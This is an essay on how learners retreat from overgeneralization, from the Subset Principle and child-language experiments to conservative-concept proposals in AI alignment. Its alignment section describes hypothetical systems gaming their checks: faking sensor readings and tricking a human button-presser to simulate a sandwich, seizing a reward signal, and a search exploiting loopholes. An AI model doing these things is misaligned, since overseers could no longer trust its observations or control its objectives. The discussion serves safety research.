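In 1986, Daniel Finer and Ellen Broselow asked six Korean speakers learning English to match sentences with pictures. The learners chose the nearer man, Mr. Thin, as the antecedent of "himself" about 92% of the time for "Mr. Fat thinks that Mr. Thin will paint himself", but only 58% of the time for "Mr. Fat asks Mr. Thin to paint himself". On Manzini and Wexler's scale, this pattern resembles Russian, where a reflexive can have an antecedent outside an infinitive clause but not outside a tensed one. The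 learners seemed to have neither the Korean value nor the English one. However, the sample was small, and choosing one picture shows which reading a learner prefers, not whether the learner considers the other impossible.

Makiko Hirakawa later tested 65 Japanese learners of English on both of Manzini and Wexler's parameters. She concluded that they carried over their Japanese settings, although some had changed them.

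In 1989, Lydia White studied a different contrast, the placement of adverbs. French speakers can put an adverb between a verb and its object, but English speakers can't say "Mary ate quickly her dinner". French speakers learning English accepted such sentences, and White concluded that the Subset Principle was not guiding them. English is narrower than French if one counts only this position. But English speakers can also say "Mary quickly ate her dinner", an order that is ungrammatical in French, so neither language's full set of adverb positions contains the other's. Still, no correct English sentence shows learners that "ate quickly her dinner" is wrong.

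In a classroom study White published in 1991, French-speaking children aged eleven and twelve kept accepting the wrong order if their lessons never covered it. Children whose teachers explained and corrected it learned to reject it, but those retested a year later had largely gone back to accepting it. We would expect this of learners who start with too wide a grammar and get almost nothing but positive examples.

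Second-language learners carry over their first language, so these studies are a poor test of whether children follow the Subset Principle. A Korean adult learning English has good evidence from Korean for distant antecedents. If she wrongly allows them in English, her error shows that the principle doesn't make her set that evidence aside when she starts English, but it is not evidence about whether she followed the principle at age three. If she gets English right, the result is equally hard to interpret, because adults often receive explicit corrections. The studies do show that learners don't automatically start with a narrow hypothesis, and that those who bring a wide one from another language may need negative examples.

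Second-language learners also overgeneralize rules of the new language itself. *When rules stick too well* tested learners of Japanese on sound-symbolic words for feelings, some of which attach to noun phrases. Learners of low and intermediate proficiency extended this pattern to two classes of words that don't allow it, but the most proficient did not. Learners are more careful with some other structures. MacWhinney cites work by Kate Wolfe Quintero on English questions, in which learners mastered the permitted types one after another and never produced ungrammatical ones like "What did the boy with read a story this morning?"

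### What makes the errors stop

Psychologists have concentrated on two ways a child could learn from ordinary sentences that "The clown laughed the man" is wrong. In preemption, she hears a different sentence with the same meaning, such as "The clown made the man laugh", where the speaker could have used the wrong one if it were allowed. In entrenchment, any use of the verb counts, so the more often she hears "laugh" without ever hearing "laughed the man", the less acceptable "laughed the man" seems. Both require her to track frequencies, which infants can do before their first birthday, according to the studies Pearl reviews.

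Brooks and Tomasello (1999), in *How children constrain their argument structure constructions*, taught invented verbs to 96 children, 32 each at ages two and a half, four and a half, and six or seven. A child might hear "Ernie's meeking the car". Half of the children also heard "It's getting meeked", another way to talk about the car. The experimenters then asked what was happening with the car, which tempted the children to say "It's meeking". Children who had heard the alternative were less likely to say this, but only from age four and a half. Families of verbs with similar meanings also influenced children only from that age, which is a problem for Pinker's claim that children's rules respect these families from the beginning.

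A second experiment, reported in *Young children's overgeneralizations with fixed transitivity verbs* (Brooks, Tomasello and colleagues, 1999), used pairs of real English verbs with similar meanings, one more familiar to children than the other. The researchers tested 72 children, 24 each at ages three, four to five, and eight, with questions that encouraged errors like "I disappeared it". Children of all ages made more errors with the less familiar verb. Entrenchment predicts this, but so does preemption, since children will also have heard more alternatives for a familiar verb.

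Later studies had the same difficulty, and their results conflicted. *Preemption versus Entrenchment* asked 72 people in each of three age groups (5–6, 9–10 and 18–22) to rate errors with many kinds of verb. A verb's overall frequency predicted how bad the errors sounded to the older children and adults, but its frequency in the closest alternative pattern did not. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* then found that frequency mattered at all ages in English, Japanese, Hindi and Hebrew, but it could not separate the two explanations because the two frequency measures were highly correlated (0.75 to 0.96, depending on the language).

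Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, reanalysed several earlier studies and found a case where preemption and entrenchment can be measured separately. "Unsqueeze" competes in meaning with "release", a different verb, so how often people use "release" is a poor guide to how often they use "squeeze". For such words, each had its own effect. Across all the studies they combined, both effects were reliable, and preemption seemed to grow stronger with age. Ambridge and colleagues suspect that neither is a separate mechanism, and that both effects result from learners trying to express what they mean.

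An invented language can separate the mechanisms by design. Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge, in *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, taught one to 80 English-speaking adults. Each sentence had a verb followed by one of two particles, "gos" or "kem". In 192 training trials, the learners heard the verb "chila" (bounce) 64 times, always with "gos". Another verb appeared only with "kem", and a third with both. The two groups heard the same sentences but learned different meanings for "kem":

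| Group | "gos" | "kem" | Does "chila gos" compete with "chila kem"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | He bounced the ball | He made the ball bounce | Yes, they mean almost the same |
| Entrenchment | He bounced the ball | The ball bounced | No, they describe different events |

The learners then rated "chila kem", which they had never heard, and "panjol kem", where "panjol" was a verb that had not appeared in the training. If 64 uses of "chila" without "kem" count as evidence, "chila kem" should sound worse than "panjol kem". In the preemption group it sounded worse, and the data were about 139 times more probable if there was an effect than if there was none. In the entrenchment group the data were about eleven times more probable if there was no effect. Across five such experiments, learners always showed preemption and never entrenchment.

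The entrenchment group reasonably ignored the missing combination. They had only seen "chila" used for somebody bouncing a ball, so nobody had had a reason to say that a ball bounced by itself. The absence of a sentence is evidence against it only when speakers had a reason to use it. The experiments leave open whether much longer exposure produces some entrenchment, as the ratings of real verbs suggest. A child hears "laugh" in far more situations than an adult can see in 192 trials.

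Perek and Goldberg (2018) point out that if two patterns in an invented language have exactly the same function, a learner can express everything by using each verb as she has heard it. In real languages the patterns usually differ in meaning or emphasis, so she sometimes has a reason to generalize by using a verb in a new pattern.

Most of this work concerns verbs and their objects. *Children learn ergative case marking in Hindi using statistical preemption* instead studies "ne", a marker that Hindi speakers add to some subjects. It found that competition between marked and unmarked subjects helps children learn where "ne" belongs, as does whether the action was intentional.

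Researchers can remove sentences from a language model's training text, which they can't do with the speech a child has already heard. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, trained models on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For a given verb, such as "laugh", they removed every sentence of the type "made her laugh" from one copy of the text, and the same number of other sentences with that verb from another. Preemption predicts that "Tommy laughed Mary" should become more probable in the first case, but it became less probable. The models seemed to treat "made her laugh" as a sign that "laugh" can also take an object, as "boil" can. The researchers found preemption only when they removed such sentences for all verbs, and the effect was weak.

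Wang and colleagues caution that results from models don't carry over directly to people, but one of their counts does bear on children. The 26 million words include only 15 sentences like "made her smile" and 33 like "made her sleep". If people learned each verb separately, through preemption alone, they would have to learn a lot from very few examples. More likely, they also rely on what verbs mean or on what they have learned about similar verbs.

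### Caution one word at a time

Young children are often cautious in what they say. Children under three who hear a new verb used only without an object rarely use it with one. In *The item-based nature of children's early syntactic development*, Tomasello reports that the vast majority of young children's early language is organized around particular words and phrases.

MacWhinney believes this caution makes the Subset Principle unnecessary. In his account, a child learns a small pattern for each word. If she first hears "more cookies" and "more milk", she assumes "more" goes with food, and widens the pattern when she hears it with something else. For "give", she learns one pattern from "Bill gives John the book" and another from sentences with "to". Her patterns are narrow because she builds them from the examples she has heard, without comparing grammars to see which allows fewer sentences.

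Gordon warns against mistaking such piecemeal learning for the Subset Principle. The two differ in practice once the child begins to generalize. The learner Fodor and Sakas described never goes beyond her list of verbs, but MacWhinney's child eventually does, because similar verbs exert what he calls analogic pressure. She says "Tom delivered the library the book" because "deliver" resembles "send" and "give". The forms she hears from adults then grow stronger in her memory and replace those supported only by analogy. MacWhinney sees this happening within a single sentence when a child says "I gived, uh, gave my friend a peach."

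This theory fits the recorded errors better than the formal rule does, and it explains why errors are more common with unfamiliar verbs, whose adult forms are still weak in memory. But it is looser, and it predicts a particular error only if one can measure how similar the verbs are and how strongly the child remembers each form. One of MacWhinney's examples also fits badly. In an experiment he cites, children took "When did the boy say he hurt himself?" to mean "when did he hurt himself" 44% of the time, but took "When did the boy say how he hurt himself?" that way only 6% of the time. He proposes that children learn the new reading cautiously and limit it to questions with "how" in the middle, but those are the questions to which they rarely gave it.

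Cautious speech doesn't prove that a child has a narrow grammar either, because she may understand much more than she is willing to say. Yael Gertner, Cynthia Fisher and Julie Eisengart showed in 2006 that 21-month-olds who hear "The duck is gorping the bunny" look at the video in which the duck is doing something to the bunny. They had never heard "gorp" before, so they must have known something about sentences with objects that goes beyond particular verbs. Yet children that age rarely use new verbs this way themselves.

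## Mathematical models that do without the Subset Principle

A child who stops saying "He giggled me" seems to have given up a rule that nothing she heard contradicted. The case for the Subset Principle assumes that learners can't do this. The principle's most serious theoretical critics reply that learners can try a wide hypothesis and later abandon it, provided they treat what they don't hear as evidence.

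### What an absence is worth

Suppose two languages are identical except that speakers of the wider one use an extra construction in 1% of their sentences. If a child hears 500 independent sentences of the wider language, the chance that none contains the construction is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7%. If she hears 500 sentences of the narrower language, that chance is 100%. Hearing 500 sentences without the construction therefore favors the narrower language by about 150 to 1, even though all of them also belong to the wider language.

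In the earlier proofs a hypothesis was only a set of sentences, and any two sets that contained the examples fitted them equally well. In these models each hypothesis also gives every sentence a probability. The wider language has to reserve some probability for sentences that nobody says, which leaves less for the sentences people do say, so the examples fit the narrower language better. If the wider language allowed a construction without specifying how often people would use it, never hearing that construction would not be evidence against the wider language.

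The calculation also assumes that the sentences are a random sample of the language in use and that speakers' habits stay the same. Gold assumed neither, so his learner must succeed even on a stream that withholds a construction for the first million sentences. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, point out that negative results in this field often depend on streams designed to mislead the learner. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) draws the same contrast between a worst case and sentences that a parent produces in the ordinary way. (One can also get round Gold's theorem by asking for less. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) cites general positive results by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan for learners that only have to generate sentences of the language, without identifying it.)

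A learner who assigns probabilities to hypotheses can favor narrow ones without a special rule. Pearl imagines a narrower language of ten sentences and a wider one that adds ten more, with all the sentences in each language equally likely. A sentence that belongs to both has a probability of 1/10 in the first and 1/20 in the second, so hearing it favors the narrower language by 2 to 1. Five such sentences favor it by 32 to 1. Pearl concludes that the child doesn't need an inborn Subset Principle. But this preference is weak at first and grows with the evidence. A child who began by thinking the wider language 1,000 times as likely would still favor it after nine such sentences and switch at the tenth, whereas the Subset Principle would never have let her choose it.

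Some statistical learners can't learn from the absence of a sentence. *A Formalist Perspective on Language Acquisition* (Yang 2018) describes a model in which a child gives each grammar a weight. For each sentence she hears, she picks a grammar at random according to the weights, then raises its weight if it can analyse the sentence and lowers it if it can't. This works when the wrong grammar sometimes fails, but a grammar that allows every sentence of the target language never does. In the simplest version of the model, the weights then drift until one grammar has taken over. If they start out equal, the wider grammar takes over half the time. To learn from absence, a child has to reward a grammar according to how strongly it predicted a sentence, not just whether it allows it.

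### Learning by the shortest description

A learner that compares probabilities still needs some initial view of which hypotheses are plausible. In *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language* (2007), Chater and Vitányi proposed that the learner should favor simple ones. If it considered only the length of the rules, it would choose the broad rule for dropping the French *l*. Their learner avoids this by adding the length of the grammar to the length of everything it has heard, encoded using that grammar, and favoring the grammar with the shortest total.

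The best code for a sentence with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so likely sentences get short codes. A grammar that allows any string of words is very short and fits all possible data, but it makes no sentence likely, so the encoded data are long. A list of the sentences heard so far makes the encoded data short, but the list itself is long.

The puzzle in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to an unknown set shows how the two lengths interact. Suppose somebody draws numbers at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and the three hypotheses below take 10, 15 and 25 bits to state.

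| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits per example | Total after 4 examples | Total after 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 10 | 3.17 | 22.7 | 73.4 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 15 | 2.81 | 26.2 | 71.1 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 25 | 2.00 | 33.0 | 65.0, if no other number has appeared |

After four examples the odd numbers give the shortest total, so the learner wrongly allows 9 and 15 if the target is the primes. An example of 7 rules out the list of the original four numbers. By the fourteenth example the primes give a shorter total than the odd numbers, because the code for the odd numbers leaves room for 9 and 15, which makes each example longer to encode, and neither number has appeared. If only the original four numbers keep appearing, the list gives the shortest total from the thirteenth example. The learner can reach any of the three answers, but it starts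 with the widest and may act on it for a while.

The same calculation applies to grammar. English speakers say "I'm gonna faint" but not "I'm gonna the store" (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2010, *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*). A grammar that allows "gonna" everywhere must use part of the code for every "going to the store" to record that the speaker didn't shorten it. If it treats both forms as equally likely, this takes one bit each time. A grammar with the restriction doesn't need that bit, so if the restriction takes 50 bits to state, it has saved that many after 50 such sentences. *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition* (Hsu and Chater, 2010) compares the restriction to an efficient appliance that costs more to buy but saves money with every use.

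By this measure, the 500 sentences in the first calculation are weaker evidence than they seemed. Each sentence without the 1% construction takes 0.0145 fewer bits to encode with the narrower grammar, so 500 save about 7 bits. The odds of 150 to 1 were decisive only because the calculation assumed that the two languages were equally plausible at the start. If the narrower grammar needs an extra rule of 50 bits, the child must hear about 3,450 sentences without the construction before she adopts it.

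### What the theorems prove

Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner considers every computer program that could have produced what it has heard, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. It predicts the next word from all of them together. The main assumption is that a computer with a source of random numbers could generate the language. Unlike the calculation with 500 sentences, this result doesn't require the sentences to be independent of one another.

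Ray Solomonoff had proved in 1978 that such a learner's expected prediction errors, suitably measured, have a finite sum however long the text is. Chater and Vitányi derived a limit on overgeneralization from this. At each point, the learner gives some probability to next words that the grammar forbids. Over an endless text, the expected sum of these probabilities is at most K/ln 2, or about 1.44 K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. Because this sum is finite, overgeneralization must shrink toward zero, so positive examples can correct a grammar that is too wide.

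For an agent that acts while it learns, this is a much weaker guarantee than the one for classes closed under intersection, which rules out such errors. If the shortest program has a million bits, the bound allows about 1.4 million errors. The ideal learner also never gives a possible sentence a probability of exactly zero, so it needs a threshold below which a sentence counts as forbidden. But a grammatical sentence can be extremely improbable, like Chater and Vitányi's example of one with a thousand clauses joined by "and". Predicting well is therefore little help in judging whether something that hardly anyone does is allowed.

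No computer can run this learner. To find the shortest program that produces a text, it would have to rule out every shorter program, including those still running, which would require solving the halting problem. A computer can approximate the answer by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close the approximation is.

In 2010 Hsu and her colleagues announced a stronger theorem, that an algorithm could identify the exact probabilities behind any computable language from independent samples. Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014) showed that the theorem was false in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, which proved that no algorithm can do this even for biased coins whose bias is a computable number. Vitányi and Chater then proved a corrected version for narrower classes, such as those in which a program can list all the candidates. The learner goes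 through the list and settles on the first candidate that keeps matching the observed frequencies. The corrected theorem covers ordinary phrase-structure grammars whose rule probabilities are fractions, so the main point about language still holds.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) objects that none of this makes learning feasible, and that the theorem loses its force once shortcuts are used to avoid the uncomputable step. Chater and Vitányi had already conceded part of this, since their results allow the learner as much data as it needs. The theorems refute an argument that learning from positive examples is impossible in principle, but they give no reason to think a child could do it by the age of five.

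### How much a child would have to hear

Comparing two particular grammars is much easier than searching through all programs. Hsu and Chater used such comparisons to estimate how long an English speaker would need to learn particular restrictions, using large collections of mostly written English as a substitute for what people hear. Some restrictions would take only a few years to learn. The slowest, which rules out "Which team do you wanna win?" but allows "Which team do you wanna beat?", would take 3,800 years, or about half that under a different assumption about the size of the child's grammar.

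English speakers typically reject the first question, so they can't have learned the restriction in the way the estimate assumes. They may have learned a more general rule that applies to many more sentences, used other cues, or been born with some constraint. Hsu and Chater leave all three possibilities open.

To test the estimates, Hsu and colleagues asked 97 native speakers to rate a correct and an incorrect sentence for each of 17 constructions. The faster the model learned a restriction, the larger the difference in ratings tended to be, with a correlation of 0.35. How often a construction occurs did not predict the difference. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) reports a correlation of 0.67 for 15 constructions and 200 speakers. These correlations are decent evidence that the estimates capture something about which restrictions are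 hard to learn, but adults' ratings can't show how they learned the restrictions as children.

### The Tolerance Principle

Yang rejects learning from absence, but the child in his model also adopts rules that are too wide and later drops them. Under his Tolerance Principle, a rule that could apply to N items is productive (the child extends it to new items) if at most N/ln N of them are exceptions. For N = 100 the limit is 21.7, so a productive rule can have up to 21 exceptions. The formula comes from an argument about speed. As Pearl explains, a rule is worth having only if it makes finding the right form faster on average, and a long list of exceptions slows the search.

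The permitted share of exceptions shrinks as vocabulary grows, from 4 of 10 words to 144 of 1,000. A child who knows few words can therefore accept a rule that she will have to give up later. Yang applies this to verbs of giving and telling, using five million words of speech to children. The speech contains 49 verbs with the right kind of meaning, and 38 occur in the pattern of "give her the hat". The other 11 are within the limit of 12, so the child extends the pattern to all such verbs, which accounts for errors like "I said her no". In a larger vocabulary of 92 verbs, only 50 allow the pattern. The other 42 far exceed the limit of 20, so the child drops the rule and uses the pattern only with verbs she has heard in it.

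The child in this account never has to decide why a particular verb is missing. The 11 missing verbs included "ship", which adults do use this way ("John shipped Bill his purchase"), and "say", which they don't. She doesn't infer from silence that any particular verb is forbidden, but absence still counts against the rule as a whole, because every verb she knows but hasn't heard in the pattern uses up part of the allowance. Yang's description of this as a retreat that uses only positive evidence is therefore not quite accurate.

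If the child dropped the rule altogether, she could not use new verbs in this pattern, yet people readily say "I texted them the score". Yang proposes that she looks for rules within smaller groups of verbs. Of the 92 verbs, 50 have one syllable, and 42 of those allow the pattern, so a rule for one-syllable verbs would pass easily. But "say" also has one syllable, so that rule would again allow "I said her no". The child must also divide verbs by meaning, and the theory's predictions then depend on which groups she considers.

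The past tense gives a sharper test. Adam, a child whose speech researchers recorded over several years, first said "feeled" shortly before he turned three. By then he had used 300 verbs, 57 of them irregular, but the Tolerance Principle allows a rule at most 52 exceptions among 300 verbs. Yang suggests that the recordings missed some of Adam's regular verbs. This is plausible because each regular verb is used less often than each irregular one, but the recorded count does not fit the principle. Pearl finds little evidence so far that children use the principle, apart from an experiment with an artificial language in which children aged five to eight behaved as it predicts.

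### When absence says little

A defender of the Subset Principle can use Yang's objection to learning from absence. Most words are rare, and most permitted combinations of words are rarer still. Adam's mother used 914 nouns with "a" or "the" in the recordings, but only 30% of them with both. Even among the 469 nouns she used at least twice, barely more than half appeared with both. Nearly all the missing combinations are good English, so a child who treated every missing combination as ungrammatical would wrongly reject much of the language.

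The arithmetic supports the objection. If speakers use a construction once in 100,000 sentences, a child who hears 500 sentences has a 99.5% chance of missing it. She would need to hear about 500,000 for its absence to be as strong evidence as in the first calculation. If excluding the construction takes an extra rule of 50 bits, a learner that seeks the shortest description would keep the wider grammar until it had heard about 3.5 million sentences. In cases like this, the critics' learner must rely almost entirely on its preference for simple grammars, which often favors the wider one. A learner that follows the Subset Principle would choose the narrower grammar from the start.

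Limited memory is another problem, because a child can notice that a construction is missing only if she has already considered it and kept some tally of the times she could have heard it. The memoryless learner that Fodor and Sakas studied can't distinguish the five-hundredth sentence without the construction from the first. A tally for one construction takes little memory, but a child can't keep one for every combination of words she might wonder about. Misheard sentences also cause trouble, because the theorem on overgeneralization assumes that everything the learner hears is grammatical.

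The sample may also be unrepresentative. Adults speak more simply to small children, so a construction can be absent from what a two-year-old hears but common elsewhere. Sentences from one conversation share a topic, so 500 of them may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent ones. Similarly, a driving system might learn from 500 safe trips, all recorded in rush-hour traffic, in which no car exceeds 50 kilometres an hour. The system can't tell whether higher speeds were forbidden or traffic made them impossible unless it has data on what the drivers wanted and whether the road ahead was clear. Another 5,000 trips recorded at the same hour would make it more confident but wouldn't help it distinguish between these explanations.

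## Thought experiments about AI systems with narrow concepts

Examples convey even less of what people intend when a system can do things that no example resembles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the Arbital article on conservative concepts, illustrates this with an early AI alignment proposal to train a system on smiling faces as examples of what it should bring about. The simplest concept that separates the smiling faces from everything else in the training data may also cover tiny molecular patterns shaped like a smile. These patterns are easier to make in large numbers than smiling people, so a powerful system might turn all the matter within its reach into them.

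Yudkowsky proposes using a conservative concept, which is simple and labels as few things as possible as positive. For smiles, it might cover only those on the faces of real people who are feeling pleasure. He thinks this comes closer to what people intended but isn't a solution, since a system with that concept might still give everyone heroin.

### The sixth burrito

The burrito problem is to get an AI system to make a burrito that is safe to eat, not just something that looks like a burrito. In Yudkowsky's version, the system sees five burritos and five other objects, and none of the ten is a poisoned burrito. A simple rule can sort all ten correctly without mentioning poison, and adding "and not poisonous" would make the rule longer without improving its fit. Negative examples might help with only one poison at a time. A system that has seen a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative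 example may still allow ricin, and one that has seen negative examples of both may still allow radioactive iodine-131.

A conservative concept relies on the positive examples instead. If the five burritos contain only ordinary ingredients, a narrow rule such as "a tortilla around beans, rice and cheese, with nothing added" excludes all three poisons, even if nobody had thought of them. The narrowest rule would allow only the exact arrangements of atoms in the five burritos, so the system could never make a sixth. But the requirement of simplicity excludes that rule because its description is very long.

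Unlike the Subset Principle, Yudkowsky's proposal also works for hypotheses that merely overlap, because it compares any two by how much they allow. The smaller hypothesis isn't always safer, though. Two pairs of intervals fitted the examples 1, 5 and 10. The proposal favours {1 to 5, 10} because it allows one number fewer than {1, 5 to 10}, but that choice is wrong if the target is {1, 5 to 10}.

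The research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) illustrates the same problem with screwdrivers. A system receives detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest concept may include tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The smallest concept includes only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, and since the system can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan, it may report that it can't make a screwdriver at all. Taylor and colleagues want a concept in between, but they are unsure whether a single definition can capture the concepts that people would intuitively call conservative.

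### Causes and methods

Two burritos can look identical in a photograph although only one is poisonous. A boundary around images that included the safe burrito would also include the poisonous one, however narrow it was. Yudkowsky therefore wants the system to draw the boundary around its model of the objects that caused the images.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate why this is difficult with the example of a system that has to put a sandwich in a room. It has a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. The system could provide a sandwich, or it could get the same readings by holding a printed picture in front of the camera, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale and tricking the person into pressing the button.

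Taylor and colleagues suggest describing each situation by features that predict what the system would observe if it took various actions. Moving the camera would expose the printed picture, so its features differ from those of a real sandwich. But the system could also connect itself to a simulated room in which every future observation fits a real sandwich, so they propose features that can change only slowly. Just before entering the simulation, the system could still look around and find no sandwich, so the situation's features are far from those of a real sandwich. They are still far away a moment later because they can't have changed much. Taylor and colleagues consider the idea unfinished, and one difficulty is that the features must be able to change from "no sandwich" to "sandwich" when the system really delivers one.

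Besides using a conservative concept of what to make, a system can plan conservatively about how to make it. To make a burrito, it would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than build machines that assemble one from atoms. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a system watches human players run around in a game and then has to move a box across a room using a character that can fly; a conservative plan keeps the character on the ground.

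This could catch mistakes in other parts of the design. Suppose the designers tell a system to have little impact on the world, but their measure of impact has a loophole that permits turning everything into pink cars. That plan would include steps such as taking stars apart. These steps resemble nothing in previously approved plans, so the system wouldn't carry them out automatically. When every ordinary plan has a serious drawback, the system could ask a person to check the unusual step.

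Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed an agent with this kind of reluctance, which Cohen describes in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. A single number sets how pessimistic the agent is. Raising it makes the agent more reluctant to cause anything unprecedented, but also means it needs more observations before it starts to act. Cohen was unsure how useful a sufficiently pessimistic agent would be.

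### Whether caution needs its own solution

Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, objected that the burrito problem mixes two cases. In the first, people have only examples and hope the system will extend "burrito" to new objects as they intend. Christiano felt hopeless about this case. In the second, a burrito is whatever would pass some test that people can actually run, and they hope only that the system won't make mistakes about the test. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a system rewarded for passing the test can learn it and make only definite burritos, without its designers having to add that caution themselves.

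Yudkowsky thought that generalizing cautiously from samples was much easier than building such a test, which would have to detect every poison that people could find with enough computing power. The system might also seize control of the reward signal, or use a poison that the test's builders didn't know about. Christiano answered that the test may need to be only modestly more powerful than the system. If people test a random 1% of the burritos, each test can use 50 times as much computing as making a burrito, and testing still uses only half as much in total as production. He said the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a strategy that would let such a test succeed.

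Random tests can train a system, but they don't protect the people who eat the 99% of burritos that aren't tested. Christiano's approach therefore depends on the system becoming careful before its mistakes are serious. An agent that has only safe demonstrations is in his first case, because it has no tests to learn from.

#### Penalizing false positives

A reader of Yudkowsky's article asked whether a conservative concept is just a classifier that avoids false positives (things it wrongly accepts). Another reader proposed penalizing false positives 100 times as heavily as false negatives, with a further penalty for complexity. Yudkowsky replied that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. The arithmetic supports him, because a simple rule that sorts all ten objects correctly has no false positives among them, so multiplying the penalty by 100 leaves it at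 zero. The heavier penalty makes a difference only if the data include negative examples that the simple rule gets wrong, such as poisoned burritos.

Alex Turner's *Open-Category Classification* (2018) proposes a penalty that doesn't depend on negative examples. It applies to the share of all possible inputs that the system claims to recognize, while the system labels everything else "unknown". Training would minimize

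error on the examples + λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × volume,

where the volume term grows with that share, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two penalties count. The volume term pushes a classifier of cat pictures to call nearly every image unknown. The complexity term keeps it from drawing a contorted boundary around exactly the cats it has seen. A comment on the post explains why the volume has to be added: if it multiplied the error instead, the classifier could reduce the product to zero by calling everything unknown.

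Turner's learner can reject an example that would enlarge the concept too much, and accept it only once similar examples arrive. One dangerous recording among the safe ones would then do less damage, but the system would also refuse permitted acts that are rare.

The volume is also hard to calculate. The number of possible color images of 256 by 256 pixels has more than 470,000 digits. In the approach Turner found most promising, a network compresses each image to a few dimensions, and a program searches that smaller space along a grid to find where the recognized regions begin. With 20 dimensions and ten grid points along each, this takes about 200 billion billion searches. If the compression discards the features that distinguish a strange object from familiar ones, the object will land among the familiar ones. Turner suggested trying the idea on very small inputs first, but reported no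 experiments.

#### Asking when the examples are ambiguous

Another comment on Yudkowsky's article predicted that machine learning researchers would treat conservative concepts as a problem of detecting ambiguity. One method for detecting ambiguity is KWIK ("Knows What It Knows"), in which the learner keeps all the hypotheses that are still plausible, classifies an object only when they agree, and otherwise asks a person. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could consist of whatever the learner finds unambiguously positive.

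If "plausible" means consistent with the examples, this is the intersection of all the consistent hypotheses. If one of those hypotheses is just the list of the five burritos, the learner has to ask about every new burrito. Taylor and colleagues add that efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple hypothesis classes, and that the useful guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be correct. A variant that relaxes this requirement may need a number of answers that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

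### A strong search inside a narrow boundary

Suppose one in a billion of the things inside a boundary is harmful. A system that picks one at random will almost certainly pick a safe one, but a system that searches for the cheapest may pick a harmful one every time, if whatever makes it harmful also makes it cheap. Taylor and colleagues quote Stuart Russell, who explains that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

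Yudkowsky accepts that this threatens his proposal. If conservatism is used to contain a very powerful search, the search may find any loophole in the definition of "conservative". He considered treating an object as exceptional if it is the only one inside the boundary with some special property that the search favors. But everything the system plans has at least one special property, which is that the system planned it.

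#### Taylor's comparison with natural burritos

Jessica Taylor's post *Learning a concept using only positive examples* offers a partial solution that limits how far the search can distort the system's choices. A system with a nanofactory receives files that give the position of every atom in some training burritos. With unlimited computing power, it learns a probability distribution b that describes how such burritos vary. If b is accurate, drawing a file from b and printing it should be about as safe as making another burrito in the usual way.

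The danger comes from restrictions. The factory may be able to print only some burritos, the feasible set f. The system could then sample from b but keep only the burritos that belong to f. If every burrito in f contains dangerous machines, it is certain to print one of those. Taylor measures the risk in "bits of unnaturalness":

k = −log₂ P_b(B ∈ f),

where B is a burrito drawn from b. If half of the natural burritos are feasible, k is 1, and if one in 1,000 is, k is about 10. For a system that samples from any other distribution d, k is the logarithm of the largest value of d(B)/b(B), the factor by which the system makes a particular burrito more likely.

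By this definition, d(B) is never more than 2ᵏ b(B). Multiplying both sides by the harm c(B), which can't be negative, and adding up over all burritos gives

E_d[c] ≤ 2ᵏ E_b[c].

The expected harm from one of the system's burritos is thus at most 2ᵏ times that from a natural burrito. If one natural burrito in a million is poisonous and k is 10 bits, at most about one in 1,000 of the system's burritos is poisonous. At 20 bits the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The inequality covers every kind of harm, including poisons nobody has thought of, which is an advantage over a list of dangers.

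Taylor points out several limits. Any new cooking method produces burritos that were previously improbable, so the system may be unable to do anything except make near copies. The bound also covers one burrito at a time. A hundred burritos with one bit each have 100 bits together, a factor of about 10³⁰, so it no longer excludes a dangerous message spread across the whole series. (For harms that simply add up, such as food poisoning, the total still at most doubles.)

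The outcome also depends heavily on b. A commenter on Taylor's post judges that the vast majority of atomic arrangements closer to one particular training burrito than to any other would be toxic. A commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning* predicts that sorting by similarity would probably fail even with millions of examples of acceptable and unacceptable burritos, because they can't cover most of what a superhuman engineer could build.

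The same inequality applies to Taylor's "quantilizer", which ranks actions by their chance of success and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely as under random choice, so the expected harm is at most 100 times as large. Taylor and colleagues think the main difficulty is finding a way to choose actions at random that is safe and whose top 1% still completes the task.

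#### The radioactive burrito

*The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) criticizes Taylor's measure with a deliberately contrived case. While people are making the training burritos, a distant gamma-ray burst raises the level of carbon-14 in all food. By the time the system makes its own, the excess has faded, so any burrito made from ordinary ingredients looks extremely unnatural. Some training burritos contained bits of tinfoil, so b allows some metal. Suppose the system is then given the option of filling its burritos with tiny machines that remove ordinary carbon-12, which raises the proportion of carbon-14 again. By Taylor's measure, this option makes the feasible set more natural.

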